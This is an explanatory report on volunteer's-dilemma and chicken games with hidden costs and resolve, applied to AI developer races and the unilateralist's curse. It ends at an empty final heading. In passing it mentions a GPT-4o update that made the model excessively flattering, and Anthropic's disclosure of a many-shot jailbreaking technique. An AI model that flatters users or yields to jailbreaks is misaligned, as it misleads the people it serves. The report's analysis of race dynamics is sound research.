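# Private information about costs and resolve in many-player chicken games

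## Chicken and the volunteer's dilemma when players hide their costs

In the game of chicken, two players are heading for a disaster that either can prevent by giving way, but each would much rather the other did. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. If one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, both may die. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear standoffs. Biologists call it hawk–dove and use it to model animals fighting over food or territory. Below, a player *yields* when it holds back at a cost to itself and *races* when it refuses to hold back.

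Here is a version with numbers, A's payoff first and B's second:

| | B yields | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A races** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does better to yield if A expects B to race (−1 against −10), and to race if A expects B to yield (+1 against 0). So there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver would want to change course alone. In one, A races and B yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. The rules don't determine which one occurs. If the drivers are alike and cannot agree on roles beforehand, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each chooses at random with fixed odds. If each races with probability q, the average payoff is −q from yielding and (1 − q) − 10q from racing. The two are equal at q = 0.1, so each driver races one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. If a crash were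 a hundred times worse, at −1,000, they would crash one time in a million. These odds depend on each driver knowing exactly how bad the other considers a crash.

When chicken has more than two players, it isn't obvious what counts as a crash. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone is saved if at least one player yields. Suppose the power fails on a street and the company will fix it as soon as one household calls, but each household would rather a neighbour did it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used the game to model "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of witnesses to an emergency to leave it to someone else to help, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968.

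N-person chicken is at the other extreme. The political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward extended chicken to many players in 1982, in work on public goods. The name can cover a family of games, but here it means only the strictest one, in which a player who races alone wins a prize and a second racer causes a catastrophe. For example, four cars might reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment. A driver who sets off while the rest wait gets across first, but if two set off, they collide.

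With two players, the volunteer's dilemma and n-person chicken have the same catastrophe rule, since disaster strikes when both race. With ten players, it takes ten racers to cause a disaster in the volunteer's dilemma and only two in n-person chicken. Many real situations have a threshold somewhere in between.

### The benchmark: everyone knows everyone's costs

In the volunteer's dilemma with n players, averting the disaster is worth v to each player, and each player who yields bears a cost c, which is smaller than v. A player who yields gets v − c for certain. A player who races gets v if at least one other player yields and 0 if nobody does.

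There are n lopsided equilibria, in each of which one player yields and the rest race. They need some way of settling who the unlucky one is. If there is none, look for the equilibrium in which everyone yields with the same probability p. Players will only mix if yielding and racing pay the same:

v − c = v × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

The term (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance that all n − 1 others race. Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/v, and from that come the two formulas that Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, restate from Diekmann's paper (they give the chance of success, which is one minus the chance of disaster below):

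- chance that a given player yields: p = 1 − (c/v)^(1/(n−1))
- chance that nobody yields: (1 − p)^n = (c/v)^(n/(n−1))

For a cost of half the benefit, c/v = 0.5, they give:

| Players | Chance that each yields | Chance that nobody yields |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

A rescue becomes less likely as the number of potential rescuers grows. A player mixes only when indifferent between racing and rescuing, which requires the chance that all the others race to be c/v, however many players there are. The chance that nobody rescues is c/v multiplied by the player's own chance of racing, which rises towards 1 as the group grows.

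The pattern is fairly robust as long as costs are known. Weesie and Franzen prove that the probability of success falls with group size even when the volunteers share the cost. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) finds the same decline when several players must yield, provided the players reach the best of the symmetric equilibria.

The mixed equilibrium is an awkward prediction of what people will do, though. At any group size, it gives each player an expected payoff of v − c, which the player could get for certain by yielding. Diekmann already noted how poor this payoff is. Weesie and Franzen report that under the game theorist John Harsanyi's solution concept, players in this position should simply volunteer. But if everyone volunteers, any one player gains by stopping, so this is not an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, a player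 has no reason to deviate, but also no positive reason to volunteer with the exact probability that keeps the others indifferent.

### What changes when costs are private

Hidden costs answer that question, and they are also more realistic. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, consider teams in which somebody has to take on an extra task. The task costs some colleagues more than others because they differ in skill and in what else they could do with the time, and nobody knows anyone else's exact cost.

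The standard model gives each player a *type*, which is whatever the player knows about itself that the others do not. Here the type is the player's cost, c. Players do not know each other's costs, but they all believe that a given player's cost is x or less with probability F(x). A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might be. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player, whatever its type, does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others' types.

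That sounds as if it could get complicated, since a strategy might in principle have players yield at some costs, race at slightly higher ones and yield again above those. It cannot, and the argument is short. Set v = 1 and suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody else will yield. Racing is then worth 0.6 to it and yielding is worth 1 − c. A player with a cost of 0.39 should yield and a player with a cost of 0.41 should race. In general, if Q is the chance that at least one other player yields, the player should yield whenever

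c < v × (1 − Q)

The player's own cost appears only on the left, so there is a single cut-off. Types below it yield and types above it race. This *threshold strategy* is the best reply to whatever the rivals do, even if they play badly.

Equilibrium adds one requirement, that the beliefs be right. If all players use the same cut-off c\*, each rival yields with probability F(c\*), and the cut-off has to satisfy

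c\* = v × [1 − F(c\*)]^(n−1)

For a player exactly at the cut-off, the cost of yielding equals the loss it expects from relying on the others. Hillenbrand and colleagues show that an equilibrium with such a cut-off exists for any continuous distribution of types. Their proof extends the one in Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994). They define a player's type as the ratio c/v, so players may also differ in how much they care about the disaster.

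The cut-off argument can fail in two ways, one of which is correlation between players' costs. The argument needs Q to be the same for every type, which holds if costs are independent. Suppose all the players sell in the same market, so that a player with a high cost of yielding infers that its rivals have high costs too. Its own high cost is a reason not to yield, but it also expects less help from the others, which is a reason to yield. The inequality then has c on both sides, and there may be no single cut-off.

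The lopsided equilibria also remain. If every possible cost is below v, there is an equilibrium in which one particular player always yields and the others always race. Treating the players alike makes sense when they have no way to assign roles, but Nöldeke and Peña note that this reasoning fails when the same players meet repeatedly and can base their behaviour on past play.

### Why rivals look random when nobody randomises

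When costs are private, each player decides whether to yield by comparing its own cost with the cut-off c\*, without randomizing. Only a player whose cost is exactly c\* would be indifferent, and this has probability zero when costs are continuously distributed. Rivals cannot see a player's cost, so to them the player appears to randomize, yielding with probability F(c\*).

In 1973 Harsanyi used this observation to defend mixed equilibria. His purification argument treats apparent randomizing as the result of small private considerations that the model leaves out. Adding a small private disturbance to each player's payoffs in a game with a mixed equilibrium produces a new game, with an equilibrium in which each type picks one action outright. As the disturbances shrink, the frequencies with which players choose each action approach the probabilities in the original mixed equilibrium.

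In a two-player example with v = 1 and each cost equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance e of an average m, the equilibrium chance of yielding is (1 − m + e)/(1 + 2e). When the average is 0.3 and costs range from 0.2 to 0.4, the cut-off is 1/3 and two thirds of types lie below it. The rival then races with probability 1/3, which confirms the solution because it equals the cost at which yielding stops being worthwhile. The table gives the results for average costs of 0.3 and 0.7.

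| Spread of costs around the average | Average 0.3: each yields | Average 0.3: nobody yields | Average 0.7: each yields | Average 0.7: nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (costs known) | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| ±0.01 | 0.696 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 0.485 |
| ±0.1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| ±0.3 | 0.625 | 0.141 | 0.375 | 0.391 |

As the private differences in cost shrink, play approaches the mixed equilibrium, as Harsanyi argued. When the differences are larger, hiding costs makes disaster more likely if the average cost of yielding is low, and less likely if it is high. In the low-cost case, with costs running from 0.2 to 0.4, the cut-off would have to be 0.34 for 70% of types to yield. But a rival who yields 70% of the time races 30% of the time, and no player should accept a cost of 0.34 to avoid a 30% chance of losing 1. The highest-cost types below that cut-off therefore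 race instead. The high-cost case matches a result that Weesie calls remarkable, that a player may become more likely to volunteer as uncertainty grows.

Purification does not justify treating every mixed equilibrium as the result of hidden information. The entry on it in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) stresses that Harsanyi's result needs strong conditions on the disturbances, including independence across players. The result also covers only small disturbances. The bottom row of the table applies when a player is quite unsure about a rival's costs, and there the known-cost formula is off by a fifth or more.

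### Hidden costs and hidden resolve

So far, each player's private information has been its cost of yielding. In chicken, it is often more natural to assume that players don't know how much danger the others will accept. A player's *resolve*, r, is its gain from racing alone divided by its loss in a catastrophe. In the drivers' table the gain is 1 and the loss is 10, so r = 0.1 for both. Two drivers might mind losing face equally, but one might believe that a crash would only dent her car. Her resolve is then much higher, and the other driver can't see it.

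A player that yields bears the cost of yielding for certain, while resolve describes the gamble a player takes by racing. Players with a high cost of yielding or high resolve race, so both kinds of private information lead to threshold strategies. Private costs suit the volunteer's dilemma, where a yielder's payoff is certain. Resolve is the better summary of a player's private information in n-person chicken, because the outcome there depends on whether a racer turns out to be alone.

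A high cost of yielding and a low concern about the disaster can be hard to tell apart from behaviour. Only the ratio c/v matters in the volunteer's dilemma, so a player who finds yielding ruinous can have the same type as one who cares little about the disaster, and the two will then act the same way. An observer who sees a player race cannot tell which kind of player it is. The difference matters a great deal to anyone hoping to change that player's mind, because compensation might persuade a player who finds yielding ruinous, while evidence about the danger might persuade one who cares little about the disaster.

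People compare AI developers to players of such games because each developer can gain by pressing ahead while its rivals hold back, but all of them lose if rushing leads to disaster. No developer can see how much a rival would lose by slowing down or how much risk that rival would accept, and executives' public statements are weak evidence of either.

When costs are known, adding players to the volunteer's dilemma raises the chance of catastrophe. When costs are hidden, adding players has two opposing effects. Each player yields less readily in a larger group, as Hillenbrand and colleagues prove for the threshold equilibrium, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a low cost of yielding. Weesie found that with enough uncertainty the second effect can outweigh the first, so that larger groups do better. Two effects also compete in N-person chicken. An extra player seems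 to add to the danger directly, since that player could be the second racer, but the others may become more cautious. Whether their caution is enough to compensate depends on what they believe about each other's resolve.

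## Deciding what counts as catastrophe and what each player hides

Before working out who yields, a modeller must decide how many players must race to cause a catastrophe, who suffers from it, what the players hide from each other, and whether their hidden traits have a common cause. Each choice can affect whether adding players increases the danger.

### How many racers it takes

In the volunteer's dilemma, one player yielding is enough to prevent catastrophe. In n-person chicken, catastrophe happens only if two or more players race, while under a stricter rule a single racer causes it. AI developers have done things that resemble each case on a small scale.

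The one-yielder rule fits a warning that any developer could give. In April 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, a way around a language model's safety training that also worked on rivals' models, and it briefed other developers before publishing. Anthropic paid for the research and disclosed a weakness in its own model, and all the developers could start on a fix. The rule does not fit OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, because someone else could still release a copy. Two recent graduates of Brown University did so that August, with a copy they had trained themselves.

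The second-racer rule suits dangers that come from haste, since a developer without a rival has time to test. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine Bing, and Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. The error hurt only Google's share price, but the rivalry plausibly caused the hurry. The rule does not suit Meta's decision in July 2024 to let anyone download its model Llama 3.1, because any harm people could do with that model would not depend on a second company releasing another.

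Meta's release fits the single-racer rule instead, because Meta could not recall the copies. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o does not fit the rule. The update made the model excessively flattering, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so one developer's mistake did not permanently decide the outcome.

Suppose each player races with probability 20%, independently of the others. The chance of catastrophe is then:

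| Catastrophe rule | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yielder is enough | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| A second racer brings disaster | 4% | 26% | 62% |
| Any single racer brings disaster | 36% | 67% | 89% |

These figures hold behaviour fixed, although group size also affects how readily each player races.

A rule that is clear for five players may be ambiguous for ten. Requiring at least three of five developers to hold back is the same as letting at most two race. If five more developers join, the rule could still require only three to hold back, or it could still let only two race. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) shows that this choice matters even when everyone knows the costs. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, each player yields more often in a larger group if the cap on racers is fixed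 and the cost is low enough, at least in the equilibrium with the most yielding.

In some models of AI races, the number of racers does not directly affect the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the danger depend on how far the most advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. A second firm at the same level adds no danger directly, though it may push the leader to go further. This is close to the single-racer rule, except that disaster is possible rather than certain.

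Catastrophe must be uncertain for the game to be interesting, because nobody gains by racing if everyone knows that any racer will destroy all the players, itself included. The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes the case where the winner's AI causes doom with probability p. A player racing alone gains W if doom is avoided and loses D if it is not, so racing beats a joint pause only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or equivalently if p is below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10%. Above the cut-off, a player races only if it underestimates the danger or expects the other to race.

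### Who suffers

With more than two players, the others may crash even if one yields, so the modeler has to decide whether the crash also harms the player who yielded. A driver who waits at the crossroads is unharmed when the others collide. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies AI races using a game in which companies advance faster by playing unsafe but risk a setback that wipes out only their own payoff, so a cautious company is also protected. Holding back offers no such protection if the feared disaster is that people lose control of a powerful AI system.

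Under the second-racer rule, if each rival races 20% of the time, a player who races in a group of five has a 59% chance of ending up in a catastrophe. If only racers suffer, yielding cuts the player's risk to zero. If everyone suffers, yielding cuts it only to 18%, because two or more of the others may still race. That drop of 41 percentage points is the chance that exactly one rival races, the only case where the player's choice decides whether a catastrophe happens.

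| Players | Risk if the player races | Risk if it yields and everyone suffers | Reduction from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 18% | 41 points |
| 10 | 87% | 56% | 30 points |
| 20 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

A player who expects many others to race has good reason to stay out if only racers are harmed, but yielding can be pointless if everyone suffers. Under the one-yielder rule, a player's choice determines whether catastrophe occurs only if all the others race, and under the single-racer rule only if none of them does.

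*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case, a two-player race in which a player that waits expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI instead. The harm from a catastrophe then lowers the payoffs from waiting and deploying by the same amount, so it deters neither player, however large it is. Tan proposes holding the developer that deploys liable, so that part of the harm is private again, but concedes that nobody could enforce this liability after an existential disaster.

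Fudenberg and Koh also assume that disaster strikes both firms, but in their model a high enough risk rules out all-out racing in equilibrium. The difference is that Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see when the other pauses and respond. The size of a shared catastrophe therefore matters if one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back. Assuming that it cannot goes much of the way towards assuming that the size doesn't matter.

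Models of catastrophe do not always count the public's losses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about outsiders' losses.

### What the players hide

A player may hide its cost of yielding or its loss in a catastrophe, and both lead to the threshold strategies already described. It may also hide its capability, which differs from a hidden cost because it directly affects rivals' chances of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed, where only the winner's safety level determines whether disaster follows. Adding teams always raises the danger if every team knows every other team's capability, but can lower it if each knows only its own and capability matters much more than risk-taking.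 In that case, only weak teams reduce safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

A firm can also hide its progress, rather than a trait it started with. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can't see a firm's advances until the firm deploys them. The longer the advances stay hidden, the bigger the lead the firm can build before the rival can react, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain.

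Finally, players may be unsure about a danger that is the same for all of them. This uncertainty alone is not private information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves both players uncertain about how much capability superintelligence requires, and if neither knows more than the other, each can base its choice on the probabilities. Private information arises when each player has its own evidence about the danger.

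A developer that would lose little by slowing down learns nothing about its own losses from hearing that slowing down would ruin a rival. But if it judges a new system safe and then hears that nine rivals with similar evidence judged theirs too dangerous to build, it has reason to doubt its own judgement. Sharing evidence might settle that disagreement, but players who want different things can still race even when they agree on every fact.

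### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study players who all want what is best for everyone but estimate it with error. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The country with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the more countries there are, the further that estimate is likely to exceed the true value, even if no country's estimates are biased on average.

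If racing is in fact dangerous and each player wrongly judges it safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of N players does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each player has a 10% chance (p) of racing by mistake, the chance of disaster under the single-racer rule is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with five players and 65% with ten. If disaster takes two racers, the figures fall to 8% and 26%. Under the one-yielder rule, all five players would have to make the mistake, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The curse can then work in reverse, since one needlessly pessimistic player can block an action that requires unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council.

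The most direct remedy is for players to share data and reasoning before acting. However, they may not know who the other players are, the information may be dangerous to spread, and well-informed people often still disagree.

A player can also correct for the curse on its own, by choosing as if its decision will determine the outcome. Under the single-racer rule, it does so only if everyone else has decided not to go ahead, which is evidence that the player is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the caution needed when values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone player should act on any estimate above zero. With two players, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1. To make this correction, players must know how many of them there are and how large their errors tend to be, and must trust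 the others to make it too. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

Players can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. If five players vote and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at the Asilomar conference the following year. But somebody has to decide who gets a vote, and a player can ignore the result and go ahead anyway. Laws have a related weakness, because when a danger crosses borders, the most permissive country decides whether other countries are exposed to it.

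*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this, but they reply that the curse could have done good by offsetting too much deference. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions such as drug trials and treaties usually contain the problem. He expects it to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

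When players also want to win, the curse explains only part of the race. A developer may go ahead because it misjudges the danger, or because it judges the danger correctly and accepts it for the prize. Voting and pooling evidence address the misjudgment but don't remove the temptation to accept a known danger.

### Whether hidden traits have a common cause

All of these percentages apply only if players err independently. Developers that read the same research and run the same safety tests may make the same errors. Suppose each of five players still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a flawed test that misleads all five at once, and the other half are independent.

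| Catastrophe rule | Independent errors | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| One yielder is enough | 0.001% | 5% |
| A second racer brings disaster | 8% | 7% |
| Any single racer brings disaster | 41% | 28% |

When mistakes have a common cause, players tend to make them together. This makes disaster less likely if one mistake is enough to cause it, because there are more occasions when nobody errs, but much more likely if safety depends on at least one player getting it right. It also makes the vote less reliable, so that it now goes wrong about 5% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues that a majority who all took their opinion from one guru should not count as many independent judges.

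Players' hidden costs can have a common cause, as among sellers in the same market. Their resolve can too, since a government could commit several developers to racing at once.

### Questions to ask of a published model

Anyone weighing a model's claim about the number of players can start with these:

- Does the model have more than two players? If not, what supports the extension to more?
- How many racers bring disaster, and how does that number change as players join?
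- Does a player that yields escape the harm?
- Can one player's restraint change what its rivals do?
- Do players hide facts about themselves, or evidence about a danger they share?
- If they hide evidence, do they learn anything from their rivals' restraint?
- Are the hidden traits independent, and does the claim survive if they are not?

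## Finding who yields when one yielder is enough

Solving the volunteer's dilemma with hidden costs means finding the cut-off c\* below which players yield. A player who races loses v if all n − 1 rivals race too, and each rival does so with probability 1 − F(c\*). At the cut-off, the average loss from racing equals the cost of yielding, which is the equation introduced earlier:

c\* = v × [1 − F(c\*)]^(n−1)

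The equation for the cut-off rarely has a neat algebraic solution, but trial and error works quickly. With five players, v = 1 and costs equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, F(c) = c and the equation is c\* = (1 − c\*)^4. If the cut-off were 0.3, all four rivals would race 24% of the time, and a player should not yield at a cost of 0.3 to avoid a 24% chance of losing 1, so 0.3 is too high. At 0.25, the rivals would all race 32% of the time, so 0.25 is too low. Narrowing the gap leads to 0.276. The exponent is n − 1 because a player deciding whether to yield should count only its rivals. Using n by mistake would give 0.245 here.

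The equation has exactly one solution. As c rises from 0 to v, the left side rises steadily, while the right side starts at v and never rises, so the two cross once. Since every best reply is a threshold strategy, this is the only equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. This assumes that F is continuous. If only a few costs are possible, the right side can jump from above the left side to below it without ever equaling it, and players whose cost is at the jump must randomize.

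Hiding the costs also removes an odd result, in which the person with the higher cost is more likely to act. Suppose two people see someone drowning, a rescue is worth 1 to each of them, and going in costs the strong swimmer 0.25 and the weak swimmer 0.75. If both know these costs and both randomize, each must stay out just often enough to make the other indifferent between going in and staying out. The weak swimmer therefore stays out 25% of the time and the strong swimmer 75%, so the weak swimmer attempts the rescue three times as often. Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, trace a three-bystander version of this example to Diekmann. When costs are hidden and everyone uses the same cut-off, only people with costs below it go in.

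### When players have different roles

The solution is unique only among equilibria in which everyone uses the same cut-off. With two players and costs uniform on 0 to 1, let A's cut-off be a and B's be b. Each player's cut-off must equal the chance that the other races, so a = 1 − b and b = 1 − a. Any two cut-offs that add up to 1 satisfy both equations. If both players use 0.5, the chance that neither yields is 25%. If A yields at any cost below 0.9 and B only below 0.1, it is 9%, and if A always yields and B never does, it is zero.

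This continuum of equilibria is peculiar to the example, but the lopsided equilibria, in which one known player always yields, can exist for any number of players. That player isn't necessarily the one with the lowest cost. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace let players with different costs revise their choices over time, with occasional mistakes, and find that play can settle on a volunteer with a fairly high cost. The symmetric solution assumes that no player has a recognised role as the volunteer. If everyone expects the market leader to yield, for instance, that solution overstates the risk that nobody will.

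### The chance that nobody yields

Disaster strikes if all n players race, which happens with probability [1 − F(c\*)]^n. The equation for the cut-off says that n − 1 of those factors multiply to c\*/v, so

chance that nobody yields = (c\*/v) × [1 − F(c\*)]

Here c\*/v is the chance that all of one player's rivals race, and 1 − F(c\*) is the chance that the player races too. The table, calculated for this report, applies the formula to costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with v = 1, so the cut-off is also each player's chance of yielding. The last column uses the known-cost formula, with every player's cost equal to the average, 0.5.

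| Players | Cut-off c\* | Nobody yields, costs hidden | Nobody yields, all costs known to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.145 | 0.463 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.497 |

When everyone knows the costs, the average number of yielders falls from 1 in a group of two to 0.74 in a group of ten. When costs are private, it rises from 1 to 1.8, because each additional player might have a very low cost.

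How safe a very large group can be depends on the lowest possible cost. Suppose the cut-off stayed clearly above that cost as players joined. Some fixed share of types would then yield, a huge group would almost certainly contain one of them, and a player at the cut-off would be paying to avoid a danger that had all but vanished. That player would do better to race. So the cut-off must sink towards the lowest possible cost, and the chance that a given player races must rise towards 1. The chance that nobody yields therefore tends to

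lowest possible cost ÷ v

If yielding might cost a player next to nothing, someone in a large enough group is almost certain to yield. If the lowest possible cost is a fifth of v, nobody yields about 20% of the time, even in a very large group. If the chance of failure were any lower, even the players with the lowest costs would leave yielding to others.

### When an extra player makes disaster less likely

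The cut-off always falls when a player joins, since at any given cut-off a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of racers. What remains is to find out what a lower cut-off does to the chance of disaster. Treat that chance as a function of the cut-off, c × [1 − F(c)]/v, and write f for the density of F, which measures how many types have costs close to a given value. The slope of the function is

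[1 − F(c) − c × f(c)] / v

An extra player lowers the cut-off. This makes disaster less likely where 1 − F(c\*) is greater than c\* × f(c\*), since the slope is then positive, and more likely where 1 − F(c\*) is smaller. The term c\* × f(c\*) is large when many types have costs near the cut-off, so that a small drop in the cut-off turns many yielders into racers.

The product c × [1 − F(c)] is also the average revenue of a seller who charges a price c to a customer whose willingness to pay has the distribution F. As the price increases, revenue rises to a peak and then falls because fewer customers buy. More players reduce the danger if the cut-off is below the revenue-maximizing price and increase it if the cut-off is above. With costs uniform on 0 to 1, that price is 0.5. The cut-off is 0.5 with two players and falls as more join, so each extra player reduces the danger.

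Raising the lowest possible cost changes the result, as the next table shows for v = 1 (own arithmetic).

| Players | Costs 0.2 to 1: cut-off | Costs 0.2 to 1: nobody yields | Costs 0.6 to 1: cut-off | Costs 0.6 to 1: nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.309 | 0.714 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.310 | 0.672 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.374 | 0.293 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.263 | 0.621 | 0.589 |
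| 100 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| limit | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

For both ranges, the dividing line is still a cut-off of 0.5. With costs from 0.6 to 1, the cut-off never falls below 0.6, so every extra player increases the danger. With costs from 0.2 to 1, the cut-off falls below 0.5 when the third player joins. The danger hardly changes at that step, then declines as more players join. The slope only describes small changes, so for a step that crosses the dividing line, one has to calculate the two probabilities and compare them.

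*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes the prediction that larger groups are less likely to succeed as "fairly robust to various perturbations of the game". Hidden costs can reverse this prediction. It holds when even the lowest cost is a large share of what is at stake, and fails when yielding might cost some players very little. The paper also finds that group size has an ambiguous effect in its own model, where effort gradually raises the chance of success instead of guaranteeing it.

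### How much uncertainty it takes

Weesie found that greater uncertainty about costs can make each player more likely to volunteer. Healy and Pate read his result as requiring more than two players, and add that uncertainty may make volunteering less likely in small groups. In the earlier two-player example, hiding costs made players more likely to yield when the average cost was high and less likely when it was low. The same reasoning gives the dividing line between these two effects in larger groups, if costs are spread symmetrically around an average m.

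When everyone knows that all costs equal m and players randomize, the expected loss from racing is m. Suppose costs are now hidden, and the share of types that yield equals the earlier probability of yielding. If that share is below one half, even the most reluctant yielder has a cost below m and strictly prefers to yield, so more types yield. If it is above one half, the most reluctant yielder has a cost above m and strictly prefers to race, so fewer types yield.

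Hiding costs therefore raises yielding when players who knew the costs would yield less than half the time. By the known-cost formula, this happens when m/v is greater than (1/2)^(n−1). With two players, the average cost must exceed half of v. The threshold falls to a quarter of v with three players, a sixteenth with five, and about a five-hundredth with ten, so in a group of ten uncertainty encourages yielding in nearly every case.

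More yielding doesn't by itself mean that larger groups do better than smaller ones. The chances that nobody yields, for an average cost of 0.5 and v = 1, are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Spread of costs around 0.5 | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (costs known) | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.420 | 0.463 | 0.5 |
| ±0.1 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.380 | 0.4 |
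| ±0.3 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.2 |
| ±0.5 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0 |

A little uncertainty about costs makes it less likely that no one yields in any group larger than two, but that risk still rises as players join. At a spread of 0.3, the risk peaks with three players and then falls. Each added player lowers the risk only at the widest spread. Weesie's finding that success can rise with group size also requires enough uncertainty. A modeller who replaces a wide range of costs with its average will get both the direction and the size of the group-size effect wrong.

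### Who might yield for almost nothing

The outcome in a large group depends on the lowest cost a member could have, so evidence about the low end of the cost distribution matters more than evidence about the average. Some people have a cost below zero, meaning they would like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for them by giving every member of a group but one a $10 bonus. Anyone could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member received the rest of that $10. Depending on the cost and on whether donors got public recognition, between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who prefers to be the donor. At the high end of the distribution, 17% to 42% refused even when nobody else could help.

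If 15% of potential players would be glad to act whatever everyone else does, the chance that a group contains none of them is 20% with ten players and under 1% with thirty. But these subjects were giving up only a few dollars, and there may be no organizations that would be as glad to abandon a product. In AI, it is easier to imagine a developer that would lose almost nothing by publishing a warning than one that would lose almost nothing by stopping work.

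Caution can have the same effect as generosity. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) studies players who judge each action by its worst possible outcome. They always yield, because the worst outcome of racing is disaster and the worst outcome of yielding is losing c. In an example where the cost of yielding is a tenth of the benefit and a fifth of each group thinks this way, the chance of disaster rises from 0.9% with two players to 3.2% with four, then drops to zero with five. It drops to zero because the example treats the fifth as an exact share, so every group of five has one such player. If members were drawn independently from a population with that share, about a third of five-player groups would have none. The chance of disaster would still approach zero as the group grew, but gradually.

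Players may also be willing to yield but unable to. Glazer and colleagues (2024) study random inability to volunteer, and *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lists their paper among those in which larger groups can do better. A simple example shows one way this can happen. Suppose yielding costs a tenth of v and each player has a 50% chance of being unable to act, which only that player knows. In groups of up to four, every able player yields because the risk that all the others are unable is high enough. Disaster then happens only if everyone is unable, so each added player halves its probability, from 25% with two players to 6.3% with four. With five or more, able players sometimes hold back in the hope that someone else will yield. The probability of disaster is 5.6% with five players and 7.7% with ten, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. Whether adding players appears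 to help therefore depends on the group sizes studied, since the risk falls up to five players and rises after that.

Larger groups can succeed more often even when everyone knows the costs, so this pattern alone is not evidence that costs are privately known. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, the cost to each volunteer shrinks exponentially as more people volunteer. Whistle-blowers are an example, since an employer finds it harder to retaliate against many people than against one. In this model, larger groups succeed more often if the cost of volunteering alone is low enough.

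A large group may also fail, even if it contains a willing member, when the task needs more than one. Bergstrom and colleagues say that their eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless the task needs widespread participation. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups in which some fraction of the members must act and costs are private. As the group grows, the chance of success under the best possible organization goes to either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls.

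### How players can gain while disaster becomes more likely

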